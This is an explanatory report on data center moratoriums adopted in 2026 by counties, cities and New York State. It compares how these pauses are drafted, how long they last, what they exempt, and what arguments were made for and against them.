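Other places need more time. DeKalb County, Georgia, has repeatedly extended its original 100-day pause while it develops a five-tier classification of data centers. Bommarito found 17 extensions in an earlier sample of 98 texts. That rate will probably rise, because many of the pauses were only months old. A local government that wants an extension usually has to explain what it has done and why it needs more time. If it has done nothing, a court may conclude that the study was a pretext.

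A moratorium can also expire before a county adopts new rules. Douglas and Troup counties in Georgia appear to have let 90-day moratoriums lapse this way, while nearby Coweta County replaced its 180-day moratorium with a permanent data center ordinance in December 2025. If so, a developer in Douglas or Troup who waited three months could apply under the same rules as before, whether or not those rules had suitable standards for data centers.

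The zoning rules that replace a moratorium usually require a special use permit and set standards for noise, distance from homes, generators and water. White County, Indiana, allows generator testing only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., requires low-emission engines and water studies, and guarantees nearby homeowners' property values for 20 years. East Wenatchee, Washington, an early example, adopted interim rules for cryptocurrency mines in March 2018 and permanent ones in 2019. The city limited where the mines could go, set noise standards and required proof that the local utility had enough capacity.

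### East Lansing's six months

East Lansing, Michigan, adopted its moratorium on March 17, 2026, before anyone had applied to build a data center there. Proposals in neighboring Lansing and Mason had caused an outcry. East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Council Delays Vote on Apartment, Places Moratorium on Data Centers* reports that, according to the council's agenda item, the zoning code did not adequately address effects on the environment, public health, the city's character and other land uses. The moratorium barred the city from considering or approving data center proposals for six months, according to WKAR's *East Lansing passes data center moratorium while evaluating zoning ordinances* (2026).

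East Lansing formed a staff workgroup to draft recommendations and planned for it to meet every two weeks. East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Weighs Data Center Rules Ahead of Moratorium Deadline* lists members from the planning and public works departments and from the environment and planning commissions. Principal planner Landon Bartley distinguished between data centers that a company builds for itself, those that lease space to customers, and hyperscale sites. This distinction is useful for the zoning rewrite because a single set of rules could treat a local company's server building like a 100 MW campus.

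The schedule made an extension likely from the start. The planning commission had until September 17 to finish its study and make recommendations, according to FOX 47 News' *East Lansing Reviews Data Center Zoning Laws*. The six-month moratorium expired the same day. The council would still have to hold a hearing and vote on the new zoning, so it needed either an early report or an extension to avoid a gap between the moratorium and the new rules. An extension would make the moratorium longer than any a Michigan appellate court has upheld.

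Michigan does not let local governments ban data centers, so the new zoning rules can control their location, size and operation but cannot make the moratorium permanent.

Lansing adopted a 182-day pause in July by a vote of 7–1, three months after the company Deep Green withdrew the downtown proposal that had started the debate (Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026)). In September, Ypsilanti gave preliminary approval to a 60-day emergency pause. Council member Patrick McLean said it would have little practical effect and complained that Michigan had "straightjacketed its cities" (WEMU's *Emergency data center moratorium one step closer to passage* (2026)). The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoriums, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part.

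### Montgomery County and the Dickerson campus

Montgomery County, Maryland, had a large proposal pending when it acted. Atmosphere Data Centers, a California company, wants to build five data centers totaling 360 MW at a former coal plant in Dickerson, beside the Potomac River. The site still has the plant's transmission lines and substation, according to Nature Forward, an environmental group that campaigned for a pause. The group reports that Atmosphere applied in 2025 to withdraw up to 2 million gallons of river water on peak days. Withdrawn water is not necessarily consumed, and earlier plans would have returned the cooling water to the river, according to *'Another piece of the puzzle'* (Barnes, 2026).

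The county's zoning code had no category for data centers. In 2024, a county hearing examiner supported an earlier plan for the site as a "cable communications system," a use the county could approve in almost any zone (Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings' *Amendment to the Hearing Examiner’s Report and Decision* (2024)). Atmosphere used the same category when it applied to build its larger campus on about 110 acres (Atmosphere DC's *Petitioner's Statement in Support of Application and Statement of Operations* (2026)).

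In January 2026, three Montgomery County Council members proposed permanent zoning rules for data centers. *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026) would have allowed data centers only in industrial zones and only after a public hearing. A data center next to a residential zone would have had to be 500 feet farther from the property line than usual. The draft also required low-emission generators and a noise study, but it set the noise limit in dBA, which gives little weight to a low hum. The sponsors acknowledged that zoning could not resolve questions about energy and water use, which needed state action.

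The sponsors wanted to avoid both unrestricted development and "insurmountable barriers" to it. Lawyers for Atmosphere wrote in March that it generally supported the stricter standards (Wallace and Cirner (2026), in *ZTA 26-01, Commercial Uses*). The draft would have left the Dickerson site eligible because it is zoned industrial.

Support for a pause grew over the spring. The Banner reported that County Executive Marc Elrich had suggested one in February, partly to keep companies from rushing through approval before stricter rules were in place. Two council members introduced competing bills for pauses of six months and two years. Elrich imposed a six-month pause by executive order in June, and Atmosphere appealed it.

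News reports sometimes blur what happened next, because two committees voted on the council's measures a week before the full council did.

| Date (2026) | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Elrich signed Executive Order 109-26 | Paused permit approvals for six months |
| July 22 | Two council committees endorsed an 18-month pause and a zoning prohibition | Sent both measures to the full council but paused nothing |
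| July 28 | Full council unanimously adopted the zoning amendment, Ordinance 20-35 | Prohibited data centers of 25 MW or more throughout the county from August 17, with no end date |
| July 28 | Full council passed Bill 19-26 by 11–0 | Replaced Elrich's pause with an 18-month one after he signed it |

On July 28, the council adopted the zoning amendment and then, in a separate vote, the moratorium, according to Montgomery Community Media's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*. The moratorium suspends permits until early 2028. The zoning amendment bars large data centers from every zone until the council changes the code again. If the council missed its own deadline, permits could in principle resume, but no zone would allow large data centers.

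The zoning amendment is therefore legally a ban, although its sponsors intend it to be temporary. In a July 15 memo, the three council members who proposed the January draft called the prohibition a "bridge" to comprehensive rules.

Both measures apply to a building or group of buildings that needs at least 25 MW, according to The Banner. Counting the whole group prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting a campus into smaller buildings. The county's existing data centers can keep operating. The moratorium also exempts new data centers below the threshold, although Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes it as a moratorium on "new data center facilities".

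Barnes reported that Dickerson was still on hold at the end of September. By then, Governor Wes Moore had created a state task force to review projects of 25 MW or more and rate how well they match state priorities, including that data centers cover their own costs. County leaders said they would consider the state's work but still make their own decisions. The county scheduled a hearing on Atmosphere's application for November 12 and 13, but even with a favorable decision, construction could not start while the prohibition applied.

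Atmosphere appealed Elrich's order, arguing that the county had improperly changed its interpretation of "cable communications system," according to Nature Forward. The council's moratorium may be harder to challenge because it went through public hearings and a full legislative vote.

### How pending applications decide what a pause stops

As introduced in May, council member Evan Glass's six-month bill would have paused new permit applications. MoCo Monitor's *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026) described the rival two-year bill as the only one that would cover the Dickerson campus. Atmosphere had already filed for zoning approval, and a six-month pause might have expired before the company needed building permits. The compromise kept Glass's bill number but applies to any project that does not yet have a building permit, according to S&P Global (2026).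 It stops the Dickerson campus because of that wording and its longer term.

Neighboring Prince George's County passed a longer, two-year moratorium on July 7, but it may stop less construction (WTOP News' *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026)). The measure blocks two early steps, preliminary subdivision plans and detailed site plans. A proposed data center in Landover had its subdivision plan approved in 2024, and county law exempts it from the site plan requirement. Nature Forward explains that construction could therefore go ahead during the moratorium.

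DeKalb County's moratorium stops officials from accepting new applications and from deciding earlier ones. In June 2026, staff refused to process a permit application for a data center on International Park Drive, and the developers appealed, according to the county's *Planning Department Staff Analysis* (2026). In Georgia, an application submitted before a moratorium may give the developer a vested right to the old rules. Maryland developers generally have to obtain a permit and begin visible construction before they gain that right, so Montgomery County has more freedom to stop a project late in the process.

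Exempting pending applications reduces the risk that a developer will sue over money it has already spent. But it also rewards companies that file quickly when they hear a pause is coming, which is the rush Elrich wanted to prevent. Only 7% of the texts that Bommarito analyzed specify what happens to applications already under review.

To tell whether a moratorium will stop a project, residents need to compare the approvals it suspends with those the project still needs. If the developer already has every approval the moratorium suspends, its length makes little difference.

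### The case for and against pausing

Brookings argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, make information public and bring residents, companies and legislators together. Otherwise, the pause may quiet opposition for a while without resolving the complaints. Brookings also doubts that local pauses will slow data center construction nationally. It opposes broad, long-term bans, which it considers a threat to the digital economy.

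The first part of this argument is persuasive, because a town that goes six months without a study still has the same weak code and can give a court one less reason to accept an extension. Some local governments include the work in the moratorium itself. The New Orleans City Council paused data centers while its planning commission held hearings on definitions and standards. In Maryland, the Howard County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026) proposed a pause and a task force to study health, safety and siting.

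The Montgomery Countryside Alliance (2026), which supported a pause in Montgomery County, asked the council to set clear deliverables and end the pause early if it finished the work. This would also address part of the industry's complaint, because developers would know what had to happen before applications resumed.

Industry representatives warn that pauses drive investors away. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums create uncertainty and can push projects to places with more predictable rules. The Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce made a similar case in *Expedited Bill 24-26, Buildings* (2026). It also argued that Dickerson was an especially suitable site because it had industrial zoning, nearby power lines and few neighbors. The chamber preferred the January zoning draft, which would have set standards without stopping work.

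A moratorium can drive away a particular project. The developer in Howell Township, Michigan, withdrew after the township adopted one, although local opposition may have been enough on its own. Atmosphere has not left Montgomery County, although it called the council's vote disappointing. It had told members that it would spend more than $70 million of its own money on a substation. A developer may wait for a site with rare advantages, but probably not for a field that resembles hundreds of others.

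The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoriums, warns that local pauses may push data centers into neighboring areas with weaker protections, so it favors statewide or national ones. A town that does not want a data center succeeds if the project moves, but the region may still get the same pollution or grid demand a few miles away, with the tax revenue going to another community.

In its *Written Testimony Expedited Bill 19-26* (2026), the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers opposed Montgomery's six-month bill as rushed and suggested that the sponsor wanted votes in the June 23 primary. Politics may have influenced the timing, but the election alone does not explain the council's support, because the council unanimously passed a longer version five weeks after the primary.

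The strongest argument for a pause is that it gives local governments bargaining power. Gannon (2026), testifying for a federation of Montgomery civic associations, complained that residents repeatedly have to evaluate major proposals after they are well advanced. A developer may have worked on a site with lawyers and engineers for a year before a part-time township board sees the plans. Bommarito says local governments can use a moratorium to seek noise limits, larger buffers and payments for infrastructure. Some developers have agreed to such conditions in return for later approval.

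A moratorium matters most where the zoning code allows data centers by right. If a project needs a rezoning, the elected board can already refuse it and can also withhold a discretionary tax break. A moratorium then adds little bargaining power, though it gives officials time to learn what to ask for. Supporters therefore overstate the case when they call a moratorium a small government's only leverage.

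Loudoun County, Virginia, changed its rules without a moratorium. But the process took more than a year, even with a large planning staff and decades of experience, and the county let applications accepted before February 2025 continue under the old rules. A rural township with one part-time planner would probably need longer, and a developer could file a complete application in the meantime.

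## Local pauses in North Carolina, Kentucky, Colorado and Arkansas

Several counties in Kentucky and Arkansas paused new data centers in 2026 before anyone had proposed one there, often after seeing a fight over a nearby project. In other places, including Charlotte, officials acted because a developer already had a site. The table lists 12 measures from North Carolina, Kentucky and Arkansas in the order they passed.

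| Place | Adopted (2026) | Vote | Length | Size threshold | Project behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daviess County, Ky. | May 28 | Unanimous | 1 year | None reported | One in neighboring Hancock County |
| Charlotte, N.C. | June 8 | Unanimous | 150 days | None reported | Two in east Charlotte |
| Lexington, Ky. | June 9 | Unanimous | Extended to October 31, 2027 | None reported | Developer's purchase of a $29 million site |
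| Bell County, Ky. | July 2 | Unanimous | 2 years | None reported | Murray Industries, 360 MW |
| Davie County, N.C. | Early July | Unanimous | 1 year | None reported | A 600-acre campus |
| London, Ky. | August | 5–1 | To September 30, 2028 | None reported | None named |
| Independence County, Ark. | August 10 | Unanimous | 5 years | None reported | None in the county |
| Mercer County, Ky. | August 11 | Unanimous | 1 year | None reported | Panattoni's "Project Bluegrass" |
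| Madison County, Ark. | Mid-August | Unanimous | 3 years | None reported | None in the county |
| Greensboro, N.C. | August 18 | 8–0, one recusal | 180 days | Over 10 MW | None named |
| Durham County, N.C. | August 25 | 4–1 | 9 months | 100,000 square feet | None named |
| Woodford County, Ky. | September 8 | Unanimous | Permanent | None reported | None in the county |

Only two of the 12 measures drew a dissenting vote. The table makes pauses look less controversial than they were because it leaves out places that considered a pause and decided against it, such as Louisville, Bowling Green and Little Rock.

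### North Carolina's patchwork

By late February, Chatham County, Gates County and the town of Canton had each paused new data centers and cryptocurrency mines for 12 months, according to Axios (2026). The chair of Chatham's board said the county needed time to "properly investigate and plan ahead", according to *Have Data Centers Hit a Tipping Point in NC?* by the environmental group NCLCV. A developer has since sued Chatham over the pause.

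State law helps explain why these places chose pauses over bans. Many local governments say a provision in a 2024 hurricane relief bill prevents them from "downzoning" land to exclude data centers. Downzoning includes removing uses that the current zoning allows. A county can still write standards during a pause, but it may struggle to turn the pause into a ban where data centers are already allowed by right.

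In western North Carolina, concern began with cryptocurrency mining. Commissioners in Haywood County, which includes Canton, started exploring rules for mines in early 2023, after mines in nearby counties produced persistent noise. The town of Clyde became the fourth local government in the county to take a position when it adopted its own 12-month pause, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds*.

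Apex, a town near Raleigh, voted in March to consider a one-year pause even though the developer there had just dropped its project (Bisnow's *Data Center Moratoriums Considered Around Raleigh-Durham*). The town could then write rules with no application pending.

Charlotte, the state's largest city, acted on June 8. The local branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation had campaigned door to door over two planned data centers in the east of the city, one owned by American Tower. An organizer said many residents had not heard of the project in their own neighborhood (Thomae, 2026, *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*). Before the June vote, Mayor Vi Lyles had broken a tie to defeat a motion for a public hearing on data centers, saying she wanted research first, according to Inside Towers' *Opposition to Data Centers Intensifies in North Carolina*.

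The campaign won a unanimous vote but may not have stopped the project that prompted it, an American Tower data center that was already under construction. WSOC TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported a warning that halting projects in the pipeline could put the city at serious legal risk.

Davie County's pause followed in early July. Commissioner Mark Jones said he would have objected to a 600-acre industrial campus in such a small rural county even if it made widgets (WFAE, 2026), so better rules on noise or water would not have resolved his objection.

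Greensboro's pause is narrower than most. It covers applications for data centers that draw more than 10 MW, about as much as 8,000 homes use, and exempts projects that already have permits or are under construction. City staff proposed 120 days, but the council extended the pause to 180, so it runs to February 14, 2027. The pause added uncertainty for the Dream Center, a long-delayed project at a local research park. *Greensboro data center moratorium raises questions about Dream Center project* (Laissle, 2026) reported that the project still faced several other regulatory hurdles.

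Three more North Carolina governments acted within about a week of Greensboro. Alamance County adopted a one-year pause after considering a two-year one. Whiteville, whose code doesn't define data centers, paused data centers and cryptocurrency mines for up to 12 months. Durham County timed its nine-month pause to end at the same time as a matching pause in the city of Durham, so that the two governments could write compatible rules. Randolph County, which borders Greensboro's county, adjusted its existing data center ordinance instead of adopting a pause, according to Diaz (2026), in *Greensboro, Randolph officials take steps to address data centers*.

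The North State Journal counted 14 North Carolina counties and 20 municipalities with moratoriums in early September, up from 11 and 17 a month earlier, according to TradesmenUp, a recruiting company for the building trades. Another tracker lists 40 measures in the state, 32 of them active, because it also includes cryptocurrency mining and battery storage. In mid-September, Statesville paused new applications for 180 days but exempted a Compass data center already underway, Urbano reported.

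In Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, Gary Salamido, president of North Carolina's chamber of commerce, repeated the industry's argument that moratoriums create uncertainty for developers. Developers also face uncertainty where there is no moratorium. In August, one withdrew an annexation request for a data center in southeast Raleigh after residents filled all 30 public comment slots.

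### Kentucky's two-year pauses

Oldham County was an early example in Kentucky, pausing data center applications for 150 days in summer 2025. The county's governing body, the fiscal court, voted 4–2 and removed draft language that would have exempted the application already filed, according to Forward Kentucky's *Oldham County passes sweeping data center moratorium*. By mid-August 2026, more than a dozen local governments in the state had passed moratoriums.

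Kentucky's legislature failed in 2026 to pass any law on the environmental or financial effects of hyperscale data centers, which left counties and cities to act alone (Niemeyer, 2026, *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers*). Utilities had reported that as many as 30 data centers were under consideration in the state.

In Kentucky, Allen, Bell and Rowan counties and the city of London all chose two-year moratoriums. Rowan County has the clearest reason for a pause that long, because it has no zoning. Harry Clark, its judge-executive (the county's top elected official), told LEX 18 that a developer could buy land and start building without the county knowing (*Rowan County approves two-year data center moratorium ahead of potential projects*, 2026). Officials want to use the time to consider a conditional use permit, which would let them review a project before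 construction. Clark called data centers "a necessary evil" and said the county was not trying to prohibit them.

Officials in London want to study how data centers have affected other communities, and the planning commission can extend the two-year moratorium by a year (LEX 18's *London City Council approves 2 year data center moratorium, EMS agreement*). Allen County's ordinance calls for research on utility capacity, environmental effects, economic benefits and the practices of similar-sized communities (WNKY's *Allen County pauses data center development for two years*).

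These are good reasons for a pause, but they do not fully explain why it should last two years. Daviess and Bullitt counties allowed one year to write rules. At the Daviess meeting, one resident argued that a year was too short to learn about health and environmental effects. Two years would also give the legislature, which next meets in 2027, time to set statewide rules, though none of these officials gave that as a reason.

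Bell County shows how hard a pause can be to enforce. Murray Industries wants to build a data center there on former coal land that still has electrical equipment. Hundreds of people filled a courthouse in late June to debate the project, and the fiscal court voted on July 2. In the commentary *Bell County has seen this movie before*, Knuckles (2026), who grew up in the county, traces residents' caution to a tannery that employed hundreds of people and polluted a local creek for years. Knuckles accepts the economic case for the data center but wants the promises about water, noise and jobs put in binding agreements.

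About a month after the vote, a contractor said the company's owner had asked him to clear brush and do other work on the site. The county attorney said site work for a data center would violate the moratorium. The local utility told state regulators that a 360 MW "Pineville project" was at least 80% likely to go ahead and that construction of a substation had begun (Niemeyer, 2026, *Bell County passed a data center moratorium. Residents worry that work continues*). The utility would not confirm that this was Murray's project, but Pineville is the county seat, and Murray had cited the same 360 MW of available power.

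Mercer County's pause applies only to unincorporated land, and the small city of Burgin has considered annexing the farmland where Panattoni wants to build. Burgin has no zoning, so after annexation no local zoning law would apply to the project. WKMS's *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the annexation passed its first reading 3–2 in July and that dozens of opponents came to the August meeting.

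In Burgin, Panattoni promised 100 permanent jobs, and the superintendent and school board members privately discussed $25 million to $30 million a year in tax revenue for the city's schools. Residents obtained those messages through a records request and also found texts in which board members mocked the project's opponents.

### Woodford County's permanent ban

On September 8, Woodford County, known for its horse farms, became the first Kentucky county to permanently ban data centers. The ban also covers landfills and large battery storage systems. Woodford is one of only about a dozen local governments nationwide that adopted a permanent ban in 2026, according to a National League of Cities list cited in *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center* (Niemeyer, 2026). No developer had proposed a data center there. Judge-Executive James Kay said developers were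 "looking at everywhere" and that residents did not want regulations in which a company might find loopholes.

Kay wanted to avoid a dispute like the one in Burgin. The county's cities, Versailles and Midway, also adopted bans, which avoided Burgin's jurisdictional problem. A developer cannot get around the county's ban by having its land annexed to either city. Midway's mayor told LEX 18 that the industry's lack of transparency was a reason to choose an outright ban (*Woodford County moves to ban data centers, citing farmland preservation*).

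Officials elsewhere in the state doubt that they can ban data centers. Charlie Castlen, Daviess County's judge-executive, said, "I don't think you can outright ban a business." Woodford's ban may not be permanent, as Kay said the community could change its rules if data centers became cleaner and less intrusive.

A Louisville committee set aside a six-month moratorium in June, and its chair called a pause an "absolute last resort". The city then considered banning data centers larger than 500,000 square feet and requiring a conditional use permit for smaller ones. Ashley Wilmes, who directs the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, objected that floor area is a poor measure of noise, pollution or energy use (Ramlagan (2026), in *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium*). Her objection is sound, because AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones in the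 same space.

### Arkansas counties and the projects elsewhere

Most of the Arkansas counties that paused data centers were not places where developers wanted to build. Union and Carroll counties adopted one-year pauses in June, and the city of Russellville adopted a six-month pause in July. In August, Independence County adopted a five-year pause and Madison County a three-year one, though neither had a known project. By August 24, five counties had paused data centers, all with Republican majorities on their quorum courts (county legislatures), according to *MAP: More Arkansas communities putting data centers on hold* (Platt, 2026).

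Independence County paused data centers for five years partly because of its experience with wind turbines. It banned turbines for three years in October 2025, then learned months later that a company had signed dozens of contracts before the ban. Brad Covington, a member of the quorum court, told the Arkansas Advocate that this "absolutely" contributed to the data center vote (*Outside of Little Rock, Arkansas counties and cities move ahead on data*, 2026). He also cited water, power and the small number of jobs. The county concluded that it should act before a developer could sign contracts. But its pause is much longer than the 32 months of pauses that the US Supreme Court considered in the Lake Tahoe case, so it could be vulnerable to a developer's legal challenge.

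The projects that worried these counties were elsewhere in Arkansas. The largest known proposal is AVAIO Digital's campus in Pulaski County, which would start at 150 MW and could grow to 1 GW, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Understanding the data center boom and debate* (2026). Google has projects in Little Rock and West Memphis, and Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion data center in Clarksville. A developer has more than 2,700 acres for a project in Miller County.

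From May onward, Pulaski County and Little Rock repeatedly tried to pass a pause on data centers. A review that month found that a county moratorium had not actually passed (Arkansas Advocate, *Data center moratorium in Arkansas’ most populous county didn’t pass, review finds*, 2026). Little Rock adopted regulations in June, and Pulaski's quorum court approved its own in September, though the county's top official could still veto them (Platt, *MAP: Arkansas’ most populous county passes data center regulations*, 2026).

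Fayetteville's rules may do more for neighbors than a short pause would. The city requires data centers to use batteries instead of generators as their primary backup power, which should reduce diesel exhaust and noise from testing. An existing data center must have its permit amended to expand.

In Clarksville, Arkansas, opposition to a $6.6 billion data center began only after developers started clearing trees (Platt, 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center in Arkansas River*). Unlike the places that paused development, Clarksville backed its project. On December 1, voters allowed the local government to issue up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for it (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Local governments issue these bonds for private projects, and the companies normally repay them. The limit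 is more than eight times the project's announced cost.

### Colorado's combined approach

Rio Grande County combined a one-year moratorium with a hyperscale ban, which suits a county that has decided against the largest sites but may accept smaller ones. The ban also keeps hyperscale projects prohibited if the county misses its own deadline. Montgomery County's zoning amendment in Maryland works similarly.

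A dry Colorado county that already knows it cannot supply a large site with water may have less reason than Rowan or London to wait for research. But a ban on all hyperscale sites also excludes those that would use dry cooling.

### What carried pauses from place to place

Officials who acted without a local proposal often cited a project in a nearby county. Dennis Harper, Allen County's judge-executive, said his county acted after seeing the "headaches" that a hyperscale proposal had caused in neighboring Simpson County. Simpson had handled that project under a zoning category meant for businesses such as laundromats and hair salons, according to Wilmes. Castlen, in Daviess County, had never heard the word "hyperscale" until news broke of a project at an idled aluminum mill in neighboring Hancock County.

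Local governments in other states also acted after developers pursued projects nearby. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached its neighbors. Manatee County, Florida, adopted a 12-month pause after neighboring DeSoto County approved a controversial project.

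There is less evidence that places feared receiving a project their neighbor had rejected, since in most of these cases the neighbor had not rejected anything. The closest case is Versailles, whose mayor said that Lexington's moratorium had brought the issue to her attention (LEX 18's *Versailles places moratorium on data centers*). She wanted to stop any projects the city did not yet know about. She may have feared displaced projects, or she may just have learned from Lexington that a pause was possible.

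Organized residents mattered most where there was a pending proposal. In Davie County, they wore orange "Davie Against Data" shirts, and in Mercer County, opponents in blue shirts had filled meetings since February. Some campaigns also promoted moratoriums directly. A Bell County petition, *Keep Industrial Data Centers Away from Bell County Homes*, gathered about 1,290 signatures and told officials that many other Kentucky communities were considering a moratorium. In Northampton County, North Carolina, a lawyer from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a regional group, spoke about the benefits of a moratorium at a public hearing, Atwater reported for North Carolina Health News.

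Residents of Little Rock and Pulaski County organized and pushed for months without winning a pause. Independence County, where officials worried about what developers could do unnoticed, adopted one without organized opposition. A pause is easier to pass where no developer has offered tax revenue or threatened to sue, which may be why some of the longest ones are in counties without a project.

Of the possible explanations for the pauses, copied text is the hardest to test. The Kentucky Resources Council offers counties a model ordinance, but it contains permanent zoning rules rather than a moratorium. It could therefore make county rules more alike after the pauses end, but it would not explain why the pauses began. In North Carolina, similar wording would not prove copying because state law specifies what every local moratorium must contain. The moratoriums also differ greatly in length,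 which suggests that officials borrowed the idea more than the text.

Familiarity with moratoriums also helped. Haywood County had already dealt with cryptocurrency mines, and Independence County with wind turbines. Several Charlotte suburbs had paused other kinds of development before the city paused data centers, according to The Charlotte Ledger's *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (2026).

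### Extensions and permanent rules

On October 8, Lexington's council voted 11–0 to extend its pause to October 31, 2027. Until then, officials cannot accept or review development plans, approve zoning changes or issue permits for data centers (Czar, 2026, *Lexington council extends data center moratorium*). Later that month, nearby Georgetown extended its pause to June 30, 2027, while it considered new restrictions and a possible ban on hyperscale sites (Czar, 2026, *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers*).

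Versailles joined the county in permanently banning data centers before the city's moratorium was due to end on December 31, 2026. Mercer County may need less time than its moratorium allows, because its planning commission had recommended a final draft of data center rules on July 30, 12 days before the moratorium passed (Mercer County's *Planning & Zoning*).

In early December, Greensboro was still undecided on a proposal to extend its pause by six months and apply it to all data centers, not only those above 10 MW (Moody, 2026, *Greensboro considers expanding data center moratorium*). Griffin reported in *Will Greensboro City Council extend data center moratorium?* that some council members saw no need for an extension after months of study.

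Charlotte's 150-day pause was due to expire around November 5 unless the council extended it. The year-long pauses in Chatham County, Gates County and Canton end in early 2027, at about the same time as Greensboro's. Developers who have waited could then apply in several places at once, under whatever rules those governments have finished by then.

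## New York's one-year halt on state permits

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to halt large new data centers. The order withholds only state environmental permits and does not affect local approvals. The legislature had passed a stricter bill six weeks earlier, and as of early December Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it.

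### Which permits and projects it covers

The order tells the state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. It therefore covers a 100 MW building even if the developer promises to run it at 40 MW. A permit is discretionary if officials weigh a project's effects before deciding, rather than checking it against fixed requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetland, air, water and stormwater permits among those the order may affect.

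A project is exempt if DEC had ruled its application complete before July 14. "Complete" means only that DEC had the information it needed for a full review, so a project can qualify without having a permit. The halt applies to all other applications, including new ones. Being under construction does not exempt a project, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A developer that has poured foundations but still needs an air permit may therefore have to stop partway.

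The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Existing data centers can keep operating, but they cannot get new discretionary permits for expansions the order covers.

### Why withholding a permit stops construction

Even if a town rezones farmland for a 300 MW data center, like the one proposed in Lysander, and issues a building permit, the developer cannot fill any protected wetlands on the site without DEC's permission. The developer also cannot install backup generators without an air permit if they need one. Lenders are unlikely to finance a building that may not be able to open.

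DEC would need grounds in the environmental rules to deny a permit, but an application on hold gets no decision, so DEC doesn't have to reject the project.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a project that needs only local approvals can still go ahead. Few data centers above 50 MW are likely to qualify, because most have dozens of diesel generators and so need a state permit. A data center with battery backup, city water and no wetlands might have a better chance.

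Local governments can still adopt their own pauses, which matter most for data centers below 50 MW. In July, the Long Island town of Brookhaven was likely to pass an 18-month moratorium, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). That moratorium would probably outlast the state's. Brookhaven's supervisor, a Republican, wanted the state to support a regional approach to choosing sites.

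### The studies and the end date

The halt lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a generic environmental impact statement. A generic statement studies the industry as a whole rather than one project. This one must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must also hold a public hearing and take comments.

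Hochul's press release, carried in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor*, says the pause will last "up to one year". But the order sets no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). If the study runs late, the halt continues past July 2027 unless Hochul changes the order.

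The order also begins a process for deciding who pays for the grid. A working group on grid connections was due within 60 days. The department must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal for connecting large users by February 12, 2027. It must also consider a fund that would make data centers pay toward grid upgrades and an insurance pool against the risk that projects never open.

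Hochul said data centers would have to generate their own power or pay a premium for using the grid. The order doesn't set those terms, which depend on a separate proceeding that the department began earlier in 2026. Cole Jermyn, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, said the order's effect would depend on this later regulatory work, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

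The state's economic development agency had 60 days to write a guide that helps local governments negotiate community benefits with developers and includes a formula for an opening request. The guide doesn't oblige developers to pay anything.

### Why Hochul acted by order

The legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 102–39 in the Assembly and 44–16 in the Senate, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Fortune (2026) reported that Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. Negotiating changes with legislative leaders would have taken time, and her office said an order could meet residents' concerns sooner.

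Politics may also have influenced the timing. Hochul was running for re-election while voters were angry about utility bills, and she had previously said that decisions about data centers should be left to municipalities. An order let her respond before November without accepting the bill's permanent rules.

| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the pause | 50 MW | 20 MW |
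| What it pauses | Discretionary DEC permits | All DEC permits and approvals |
| Projects that escape | Those with applications DEC had ruled complete | Those that start construction by the day the law takes effect |
| Expansions | Covered | Exempt if they need only changes to existing permits |
| End of the pause | When the study is complete | One year after the law takes effect |
| Study | No deadline | Due within 18 months |
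| Permanent rules | None yet; agencies to propose some | Rates, renewable energy, community funding and labor |

The bill is stricter overall, but the order is stricter on expansions and on projects that started construction before getting all their permits. The bill's pause could also end six months before its own study is due, so DEC might have to decide on applications without the findings the pause was meant to provide.

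The order is easier to undo because a governor can withdraw it without a vote. It may also be easier to challenge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says it is unsettled whether a governor can suspend permit processing this way and whether the order creates new rules without the required procedure.

### What the bill would add

Most of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) consists of permanent rules. It would require a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC approves a data center of 20 MW or more. The hearing notice would have to describe the project's expected energy and water use and list the tax incentives it had received or requested. Residents elsewhere have often had to file records requests to get this information.

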